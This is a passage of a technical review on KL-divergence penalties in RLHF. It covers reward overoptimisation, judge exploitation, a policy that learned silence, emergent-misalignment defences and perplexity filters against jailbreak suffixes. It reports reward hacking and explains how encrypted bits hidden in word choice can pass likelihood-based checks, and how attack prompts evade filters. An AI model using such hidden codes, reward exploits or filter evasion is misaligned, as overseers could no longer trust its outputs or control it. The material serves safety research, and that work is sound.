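$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(V,X)}$$

This fraction is always positive if true value varies more than the error, but it can be negative if true value varies less. For example, if true value has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of proxy reward lowers true value by a quarter of a point. Heavy tails combined with dependence between true value and error can be even worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, where errors tend to be largest when true value is small, requiring a proxy score above 100 lowers the average true value from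 1 to about 0.0001, close to the minimum possible value of zero.

### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Each model scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

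Random samples rarely reach the highest rewards, so the experiment also used a search program that alters a string step by step to raise its reward. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33 for Llama's own texts. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, or about −10 per token, which is nearly as improbable as random tokens. Suppose a policy copies Llama 99% of the time and writes this string the other 1%. Its KL divergence from Llama is about 0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6), or 13.35 nats, and its average reward is only 0.026 higher. A policy with the same KL divergence could instead return only outputs whose rewards are in the top 1 in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

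This is reassuring about that string, but nearly all of the KL divergence needed to produce it comes from its improbability. Producing a fluent exploit with a log-probability of −100 at the same 1% rate would require just 0.95 nats. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it cannot rule out others that require less divergence or earn more reward. A light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that its error is light-tailed. If light tails were enough, too much optimisation would do no harm, but Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton had already found in 2023 that it does. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and true value depend on each other. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

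### Replies to the heavy-tail result

The simplest remedy is to give the reward a low maximum, which restores the ratio cap of exp(R/β) from the previous section. A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so its reward always has some maximum, but the theorem is still a good guide when that maximum is huge. Kwa and colleagues warn that bounding the reward can introduce its own error. For example, a trading agent with a bounded reward has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the bounds.

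Developers could also replace KL with another divergence, such as chi-squared. In the table's first row, the policy's chi-squared divergence from the reference is about 100 million, and it grows as the threshold rises. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a chi-squared budget of 10 limits the average gain from these errors to 2.7 points. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL (order 1), the logarithm of one plus chi-squared (order 2) and the logarithm of the largest probability ratio (infinite order). The paper proves that a fixed budget at any order above 1 keeps the reward finite for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), including the heavy tails where θ is below 1. The theorem doesn't cover power laws, like the one in the table, because their tails are even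 heavier.

Neither remedy corrects the reward itself. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a reference model that writes one of K bad outputs with total probability ε, and an automatic judge that wrongly prefers those outputs. When ε is 0.1%, β is 0.1 and the judge scores bad outputs one point above good ones, the optimal policy writes bad outputs 96% of the time.

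Expert labels can correct the judge, but labelling typical outputs of the reference model is inefficient because bad outputs rarely appear among them. In an example with 100 bad outputs, the paper's theorem implies that even 71,000 such labels would very probably leave the policy writing bad outputs most of the time. The proposed alternative is to draw samples from a policy already optimised against the judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs. About 1,500 labels then suffice for 95% confidence. The example is deliberately harsh because each label corrects only its own output, whereas a real judge may generalise. The general method also assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which developers usually cannot check.

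### Closeness to an imitator is not closeness to people

The guarantees so far concern distance from the reference model, which only approximates the trusted people it imitates. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two models can each be very close to a third and infinitely far from each other.

Suppose trusted people never take a certain action, and the reference gives it a probability of 0.1%. The people's KL divergence from the reference is only 0.001 nats, so the reference fits them very well. A policy identical to the reference has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes takes the action. A policy allowed to diverge from the reference by 1 nat could take the action 22% of the time. Training on human text doesn't prevent this, because it minimises the people's divergence from the reference,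 which heavily penalises a model for missing things people do but barely penalises it for giving a small probability to things they don't do.

A perfect Bayesian imitator has the same weakness. Suppose it assigns 99.99% probability to a person conversing normally and 0.01% to the person staying silent from now on. A policy that is always silent then has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats. This bound holds for any number of replies, because after some silence the imitator assigns a high probability to more of it, so further silence adds very little to the divergence.

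Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating the actions, and each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior weight. Adding an instruction to any program that predicts the trusted people can produce one that stops imitating them and pursues reward once event E happens. Until then, both programs make the same predictions, so no data can change their relative weight. If the instruction takes Δ bits, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief stays on such modified programs. A policy that pursues near-optimal reward after E therefore has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its existence.

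The size of Δ depends on the length of the instruction, which has to include descriptions of the event and the reward function, a number that sets how close to optimal the policy must get, and some code for planning. Cohen and colleagues call the planning code small but don't calculate its length. A budget of 10 nats equals only 14 bits, which is surely too few for all this, so the theorem has little bearing on a single short reply. It matters more for an agent that acts for a long time, because a 1,000-bit instruction makes Δ at most 693 nats, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions.

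More imitation data hardly helps, since Δ does not depend on the amount of data. Data can refute a hypothesis only about situations that have occurred. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened increases more slowly than any unbounded computable function. A policy can also imitate the reference without penalty until such an event occurs. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

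### From ideal induction to neural networks

No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, and a trained network is not an explicit mixture of programs. Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to take the theorem seriously anyway. One is Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they are also biased towards short programs. The other is an experiment in which a policy trained to act as a teacher, with the language model Mixtral as its reference, used most of its KL budget to switch to saying almost nothing.

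The experiment supports the part of the argument about the penalty, since the policy found a simple behaviour that was penalised heavily at the start and only lightly after that. It doesn't test whether reward-seeking is such a behaviour. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, and a plan to take control of one's own reward may be much harder for a network to represent. The theorem is therefore better evidence about repetition and other simple patterns in today's models than about elaborate schemes.

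Reward often generalises further than examples of normal behaviour do. A chess win is worth the same however strange the moves, but examples of human play don't determine what a person would do in a position nobody has reached. One objection is that an agent able to work out what would earn reward in a new situation could also work out what normal behaviour would be there, and that may be true in many cases.

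### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a reference model that underestimates probabilities when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had designed such an imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022). It ranks hypotheses about the person by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses gives. If one gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the imitator uses 50% and 30%. It asks the person to choose the remaining 20% of the time.

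This restores the guarantee. As long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. The ratio of policy to imitator is then at least as large as the ratio of policy to person, for every action:

$$\nu_\alpha(a) \le \tau(a)\ \text{ for every action } a \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\nu_\alpha) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\tau)$$

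Here ν_α is the cautious imitator and τ is the person. Any policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person, and it cannot do anything the person would never do. The true description stays among the hypotheses with probability at least 1 − δ if α is smaller than δ times that description's prior weight.

The imitator also asks for help less and less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability that it asks at each step, the sum over infinite time is finite, so it can't keep asking 10% of the time forever. They tested it on a simulated travel agency with three fussy clients, using about half a million hypotheses about how an employee picks restaurants. They report that over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client quit. Roughly 12,000 steps in each run called for a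 recommendation, so it asked on about 4% of those.

Nobody knows how to build this for language. A computer can store half a million hypotheses, but there are far too many hypotheses about how people write. If the shortest adequate description of the person takes 1,000 bits, α has to be below 2^(−1000), and the imitator must track an astronomical number of alternatives. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and use the lowest probability any of them gives. But networks trained on the same text may all make the same mistake, and taking the minimum would not correct it. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this approximation where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover every relevant hypothesis. A policy tied to such a reference would also need people available to answer its questions, or permission to do nothing.

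### Information in the choice of words

Even a perfect reference has a limitation if the score ignores why the policy chose one ordinary wording over another. Let s be a secret, such as an intermediate result, and suppose that the reference's wording doesn't depend on it. Write π(y | s) for the policy's probability of text y given the secret, and π̄ for its overall distribution of texts, averaged over secrets. Then

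$$\mathbb{E}_s\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\rho\big) = I(s;y) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

The mutual information I(s; y) measures how much the text reveals about the secret. The identity follows from writing the log ratio of π(y | s) to ρ(y) as the sum of two log ratios, π(y | s) to π̄(y) and π̄(y) to ρ(y), and averaging each.

Suppose the reference model opens its answers with one of 16 sentences, all equally likely. A policy chooses among the same 16 sentences according to a four-bit secret. Anyone who knows which sentence stands for which secret can read all four bits from the opening. Each opening has its usual perplexity, and over many secrets each appears as often as before, so the overall KL divergence is zero. But given the secret, the policy puts all its probability on a sentence that the reference uses one time in 16, so the KL divergence is ln 16, or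 2.77 nats.

A perplexity filter or a fluency penalty based on likelihood alone therefore does not limit such a code. The code raises the KL penalty only through the entropy term, because the secret fully determines the policy's wording. The divergence must be computed separately for each prompt, including whatever part determines the secret, because comparing pooled outputs would show no difference.

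Ordinary-looking text can carry a lot of hidden information. If the reference model's own outputs have a perplexity of 8, each token involves about three bits of free choice. A policy could sample tokens using encrypted secret bits in place of the usual random numbers, which would hide about 300 bits in 100 tokens. Averaged over possible secrets, its texts would have practically the same distribution as the reference model's.

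A KL budget per prompt caps the hidden information, since neither term on the right of the identity can be negative. A budget of ten nats allows at most 14.4 bits. Best-of-n with n = 100 has a divergence of at most 3.6 nats, which limits the hidden information to 5.2 bits, even if the selection score depends on the secret. Small budgets still leave room for short signals. A yes-or-no signal needs at most 0.69 nats, and a warning that applies to 1% of prompts needs only 0.056 nats on average if it uses a phrase that the reference writes 1% of the time.

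A penalty subtracts from the reward but does not impose a hard limit. With β = 0.1, the penalty for the four-bit code is 0.28 points of reward, so training favors the code if using it raises the expected reward by more than that.

The KL divergence is also only an upper limit on hidden information. A policy that always uses the same opening is 2.77 nats from the reference too, though its opening reveals nothing. The divergence doesn't distinguish a code from a plain statement either. If the reference assigns equal probability to each of a question's 16 possible answers, a policy that openly states the correct one diverges from the reference by the same 2.77 nats as a policy that encodes it in an opening sentence.

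## Training experiments with a KL penalty

Researchers test the effects of a KL penalty by training a policy on a flawed reward and then scoring it on the goal that the reward was meant to represent. If the goal is human approval, scoring is expensive because people have to rate outputs from every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

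### True reward against KL

Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores counted as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the labels for testing, and fitted smaller proxy reward models to the rest. Then they optimised policies from the GPT-3 family against the proxies, with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling. The proxy score kept rising as the policies moved away from the starting model. The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fit the gold score well:

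$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the initial gain steeper, and a larger β makes the decline start earlier. Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times what it was when the score peaked. Under the second, the multiple is four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

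Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be optimised further before the gold score fell. The size of the policy mattered much less, and policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it again through over-optimisation. A change to the policy can increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. A KL budget that works for one training method is therefore a poor guide for another.

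The same curve appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained directly on preferences, as in DPO, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in the KL divergence. But a developer with 20,000 comparisons cannot use these curves to decide in advance how many nats of divergence to allow. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons without finding an explicit law for its effect.

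### Adding the penalty

None of those runs had an explicit KL penalty. Gao and colleagues tested the penalty separately, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty's weight. Penalised runs levelled off sooner, as if they had been stopped early. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given divergence, but the gold score didn't rise with it, so all of the extra proxy reward was error.

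Early stopping is useful when the gold score can't be observed. But the penalty coefficient β determines where the run levels off, and that may not be where the gold score peaks. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may be sensitive to the training settings. Their runs without the penalty were still constrained, because PPO keeps each update close to a recent version of the policy. This indirect constraint seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

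*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with newer models. The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on scores from a 14-billion-parameter judge, with KL weights from 0 to 0.1, and used a much larger judge as the gold standard. Reward hacking was similar at every weight.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found a clearer benefit. They trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In some runs a fixed rule checked the answer, and in others a small language model saw the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. They compared the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which steers training towards policies whose reward changes little when the weights change slightly.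 This method is based on the theory that exploits tend to be narrow peaks in the reward.

| Reward and model size | Accuracy before training | No constraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
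| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without a constraint, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy lost the ability to answer correctly. The KL penalty prevented that collapse. When a fixed rule that is much harder to exploit replaced the judge, the penalty brought no benefit and lowered the smaller model's performance by eight percentage points.

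Early stopping might have helped the judged runs too, because their accuracy peaked early and then fell. But it cannot explain all of the penalty's benefit. In another experiment, on general instructions, Ackermann and colleagues used early stopping for every run, and a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with the penalty won 52.8% of comparisons against reference answers, compared with 44.2% without it. So Gao and colleagues' finding doesn't hold in every setting.

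Ackermann and colleagues got even better results by periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, this raised its win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed penalty weight did as well. But replacing the reference model weakens the guarantee. Ackermann and colleagues show that the optimal policy after i rounds is the same as under a single penalty with weight β/i relative to the original model. With β = 0.1 and a reward between 0 and 1, three rounds raise the cap on the probability ratio from e¹⁰ to e³⁰, or about ten trillion.

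One problem is that a KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model, regardless of direction. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about its own sweep of penalty weights, in which higher weights kept a small policy near the reference but also restricted its exploration. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) states an exact version for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If a faulty checker accepts both a right and a wrong answer, the optimal policy multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor. Wrong answers therefore make up the same share of accepted answers as they did under the reference model, whatever the penalty weight β.

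Training can miss that optimum in either direction. Li and colleagues trained a tiny network on single-digit multiplication, which let them compute every probability exactly. Before training, wrong answers held about 13% of the probability on answers the checker accepted. When each wrong answer passed the checker on only one of 64 problems, training cut this share to 2.5%, because the other 63 problems taught the network to avoid that answer. When the same wrong answer passed on every problem, the share averaged 16% and varied widely between runs. When the learning rate was tripled, it rose by 60 percentage points. The formula for the optimal policy does not predict any of these differences.

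### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues trained a policy under a hard KL budget to write the teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral, the policy's reference model, wrote the student's side. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. The conversation ended after 256 tokens. In ordinary conversations, a cheerful student is a reasonable sign of good teaching, but a teacher should not care only about the student's mood.

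The researchers first tried the usual per-token KL penalty but couldn't find a weight that worked. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a weight large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning anything. So they built a network that cannot exceed a given KL divergence over a whole conversation, and gradually raised the limit during training to 10 or 20 nats.

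With 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty line from the student, which the classifier rates as neutral, earning 0.5. Silent exchanges are also shorter, so more of them fit in a conversation. If an ordinary exchange takes 40 tokens and earns 0.9, while a silent one takes 8 tokens and earns 0.5, a conversation has room for six ordinary exchanges worth 5.4 points in total or 32 silent ones worth 16. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges.

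As in the earlier example of a policy that is always silent, nearly all of the KL divergence came at the start. The first empty lines each added several nats, and after a few of them further silence added almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, the policy couldn't make the change in spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it still used most of them to move towards silence and partly succeeded.

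GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the unmodified Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat policy 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat policy 84.7% of the time. It preferred the 10-nat policy to the 20-nat policy 82.3% of the time. It also rated the Mixtral teacher as more complex and unpredictable than the 20-nat policy in 96% of pairs.

The experiment is small, with one task and six trained policies. The judge was weak even for 2024, but a weak judge can tell when a teacher has stopped talking. Cohen and colleagues also make a rough comparison with real people. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." The policy was therefore probably much further from human teachers than from the model that imitated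 them, which is the gap their theorem describes.

### Total KL and KL per token

Spread over 256 tokens, 20 nats averages 0.08 nats per token. This average is misleading because the KL is concentrated at a single switch, which changes everything after it. In a conversation four times as long, the average would fall to 0.02 nats per token, even though a larger share of the text would come after the switch.

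Cohen and colleagues checked this by lengthening the conversations without raising the budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and went up with 20, even though a longer conversation lowers the average budget per turn, which would suggest more normal behavior from the teacher.

Strictly capping the KL divergence at every token wouldn't solve the problem either. A cap of 0.08 nats lets a policy raise a token's probability from 0.1% to about 3%. If that token starts a lasting silence and the policy has a chance to write it on each of 25 turns, the policy will fall silent in more than half of its conversations.

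Episode length also matters when the constraint is a penalty, because the reward for a switch grows with length while the penalty for it stays the same. In the example above, silence earns 10.6 points more than talking over 256 tokens, and 21.2 points more over 512. If switching takes 15 nats and the penalty is one point per nat, the penalty prevents the switch at 256 tokens but not at 512. A penalty weight tuned on short tasks may be too low for an agent that works for hours.

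### Constraining the states a policy reaches

Harm can also build up from many small changes, each of which adds little to the KL penalty. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a simulated insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward gives too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy can choose doses only slightly smaller than the reference policy's, so each action looks normal while the patient's blood sugar drifts far out of the healthy range.

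They therefore constrain the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state or state-action pair. They estimate the divergence with a second network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. A KL budget on the whole sequence of actions would also limit which states the policy visits, but over thousands of steps, small useful changes would use up a tight budget as quickly as harmful ones.

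Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a bound. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward U and true reward V under the reference policy, and measure the gains ΔU and ΔV from that policy's averages. Then

$$\frac{\Delta V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta U}{\sigma_U} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,D_{\chi^2}}\right)$$

where σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the reference policy and the chi-squared divergence compares occupancy measures. With a correlation of 0.8 and a divergence of 1, true reward must have improved if the proxy has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. They prove that almost no constraint on actions alone can give such a bound.

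The experiments covered five settings. In the traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of all cars, while the true goal is short journeys. An unconstrained policy blocked the motorway's entry ramps, so the cars already on the motorway drove fast and the others waited indefinitely. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward leaves out the political cost of lockdowns. In a toy grid world, a robot that should water tomato plants earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear to be watered. In the RLHF setting, a small reward model provides the proxy reward and a larger one provides the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

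| Setting | Reference policy | No constraint | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

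The ordinary KL penalty prevented the disaster in every setting, but in the pandemic and insulin simulations it also prevented any real improvement over the reference policy. Constraining states as well as actions recovered most of the possible gain for insulin but only a little of it for the pandemic. In RLHF the two kinds of constraint are equivalent, because a chatbot's single reply is the whole episode. The small advantage of chi-squared over KL there is within the variation between runs.

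These figures are for the best penalty weight in each case, and choosing that weight requires the true reward, which a developer wouldn't have. Laidlaw and colleagues found, however, that the constraint on states worked over a wider range of weights. Constraining states should matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations, where the model's actions affect the situations it faces later.

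### KL as a defence during fine-tuning

The penalty serves a different purpose when a company lets customers fine-tune its models. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, can misbehave on unrelated questions, for instance by suggesting self-harm to someone who asks for everyday advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original, safe model prevents it.

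Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty in supervised training, which uses example answers and no reward. The penalty compares the next-token probabilities of the trained model and the frozen reference at each position in those answers, whereas RLHF compares them on the policy's own outputs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one of four fields. An AI judge then counted misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field. They wanted the count to fall for general questions and stay high for same-field questions, because a good defence should let the customer's training work without spreading beyond its field.

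| Training data | General questions, no defence | General questions, KL penalty | Same field, no defence | Same field, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% | 0.4% | 51.6% | 25.7% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% | 2.2% | 22.7% | 8.7% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% | 1.6% | 51.7% | 35.8% |
| Security advice | 26.3% | 2.0% | 16.8% | 6.6% |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the general misalignment in every field and made the answers more coherent. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was between 86% and 100%. But the model also learned much less from the training data. That data was harmful, but the penalty also makes it harder to learn from harmless data.

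Kaczér and colleagues wrote algebra exercises in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings. Models fine-tuned without the KL penalty got 30% to 38% of these exercises right, while those fine-tuned with it got 1% or less. When the symbols kept their usual meanings, the penalised model got 48% right and the unpenalised one 37%. The penalty also raised the score on questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, from 41.6% to 44.6%. One possible reason is that the answers are copied from the texts, so they don't contradict anything the original model has learned. Most of these figures come from single runs, but the gain on Faroese held up in repeats.

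How much the KL penalty lowers accuracy in reinforcement learning depends on its weight, β. A 3-billion-parameter model answered 66% of maths problems correctly before training and 91% after training without a penalty. When trained with the penalty, it answered 88% correctly at β = 0.1, 78% at 0.3, and 61% at 1.0, which was lower than before training.

More selective defences did better. The best overall defence in the comparison by Kaczér and colleagues adds ordinary instruction data equal to 5% of the training set, choosing examples to which deliberately misaligned models assign much lower probabilities than the safe model does. This cut general misalignment by 94% on average without impairing learning in the field being trained on, though the answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty. Like the KL penalty, this defence relies on likelihood under frozen models, but it uses likelihood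 to select data and leaves the policy unconstrained.

Another option is to apply the penalty only where safety is at stake. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes measuring the divergence from the safe model on a separate set of safety examples, so that the penalty doesn't directly oppose the customer's data. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) found 20 internal features that can switch misalignment on and off in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and penalised only changes that push these features in the harmful direction. Averaged over six fields, this reduced general misalignment by 93% and learning in the field by 4%, a better trade-off than the KL penalty gave at any weight they tried. Some trade-off may be hard to avoid. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods for preventing emergent misalignment and similar failures, and consistently found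 a trade-off between capability and alignment.

### Stronger optimisation

A constraint can look effective because the training was weak. Cohen and colleagues trained four policies with a KL budget of 10 nats and discarded one, which had earned much less reward than the other three. Since all four had the same budget, the difference came from the training. Someone who had trained only the discarded policy might have credited the budget with an effect of poor optimisation.

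More training can also undo a defence. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued past the first pass through the data, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties on the 20 features. Their tests suggest that other features in the network had begun to produce it instead. Gao and colleagues expect that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

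Within the tested range, a developer can use these results to judge the direction of a KL penalty's effect and roughly how much it will reduce learning. For an optimiser well beyond that range, the developer can rely only on the proved bounds.

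## Tests of perplexity filters against adversarial prompts

A perplexity filter scores each prompt before the guarded model answers, and either blocks any prompt whose perplexity is too high or sends it on for closer checks. The filter has to withstand people who try to get past it, whereas in the training experiments the pressure on the constraint came from a training process.

The idea dates from 2023. As Alon and Kamfonas recount, Andy Zou and colleagues had just published the program that optimises a suffix until a chatbot complies with a forbidden request. Suffixes found on open models, whose weights anyone can download, also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. The search did not reward readable text, so the suffixes were a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation with very high perplexity.

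### How the filter works

The filter calculates the prompt's perplexity under a reference model, often GPT-2, and compares it with a threshold.

Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide an attack. Suppose a 15-token request has a perplexity of 50 and the 20-token suffix after it has a perplexity of 10,000. The whole prompt scores about 1,030, so a threshold of 1,000 catches it. If the same suffix follows a 300-token email that also has a perplexity of 50, the whole text scores only about 70. Scoring the prompt in windows avoids this. A window that falls inside the suffix still scores about 10,000, however long the email is, and one high-scoring window is enough to block the prompt.

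Checking a text window by window raises the risk of a false alarm, because any window can trigger the filter. If each window of a harmless text has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter blocks about 14% of harmless texts that are 30 windows long. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a method that tries to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack, rather than whole windows. In principle, a developer could then remove the suspicious tokens and have the model answer the rest.

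Developers can set a perplexity filter's threshold using either hostile or harmless prompts. NVIDIA currently offers a filter whose documentation, *Jailbreak Protection*, gives a default threshold of 1,845.65 for its check on the beginning and end of a prompt. NVIDIA chose this number because it is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 optimised attacks. The filter therefore catches 49 of those 50, but this doesn't show how well it would catch new ones. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind used harmless emails instead and set the threshold to flag 1% of them. With this method, a developer knows the rate of false alarms in advance, as long as real traffic resembles the sample.

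### The first tests

Alon and Kamfonas generated 1,407 attack prompts by machine and added 79 jailbreaks written by people. They compared these with about 175,000 ordinary prompts from public collections. Under GPT-2, nearly 90% of the machine-generated attacks had a perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks.

Attack prompts are fairly long because the suffix follows a complete request, whereas many of the harmless prompts with huge perplexities were very short. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. They measured its performance with the F2 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct and gives more weight to the first. The classifier scored 94.2%, compared with 87.2% for the best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000.

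These scores imply that the threshold alone raised a few dozen false alarms on about 26,000 ordinary test prompts, while the classifier raised one or two. The test set contained fewer than 400 attacks, a far larger share than most services would see, so false alarms would make up more of the flagged prompts on those services. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 hand-written ones, which had perplexities like those of normal text.

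Jain and colleagues tested the filter on five open chat models. It caught every optimised prompt on four of them and about 99% on the fifth. It also flagged some ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard collection, averaging 6.3% when it scored whole prompts and 8.9% when it scored windows. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% depending on the model. These rates are far higher than those implied by Alon and Kamfonas's scores, probably because Jain and colleagues used a stricter threshold, the highest perplexity in AdvBench.

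They concluded that dropping one harmless prompt in ten would be "untenable", but they were more optimistic about how well the filter would work against an attacker who knew about it. When they also had the attack program aim for low perplexity, it could not achieve both goals. With enough weight on low perplexity, nearly all of its prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about one in five passed the windowed filter. At that weight the suffixes also stopped working, and the target model complied about as often as it did with the request alone.

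The explanation is that text is hard to search. An attack on an image classifier can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount, and one calculation gives the direction of every adjustment. A text attack has to swap whole tokens and run the model to see whether each swap helped. The attacks in this study used 513,000 model evaluations, which Jain and colleagues estimated to be five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images need. Requiring fluency rules out most swaps at each position, and few of the remaining ones also make the model more likely to comply. The finding therefore applies to the search programs of 2023 and does not show that fluent attacks are impossible. Jain and colleagues warned that the weakness of these programs might not last.

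### Results since then

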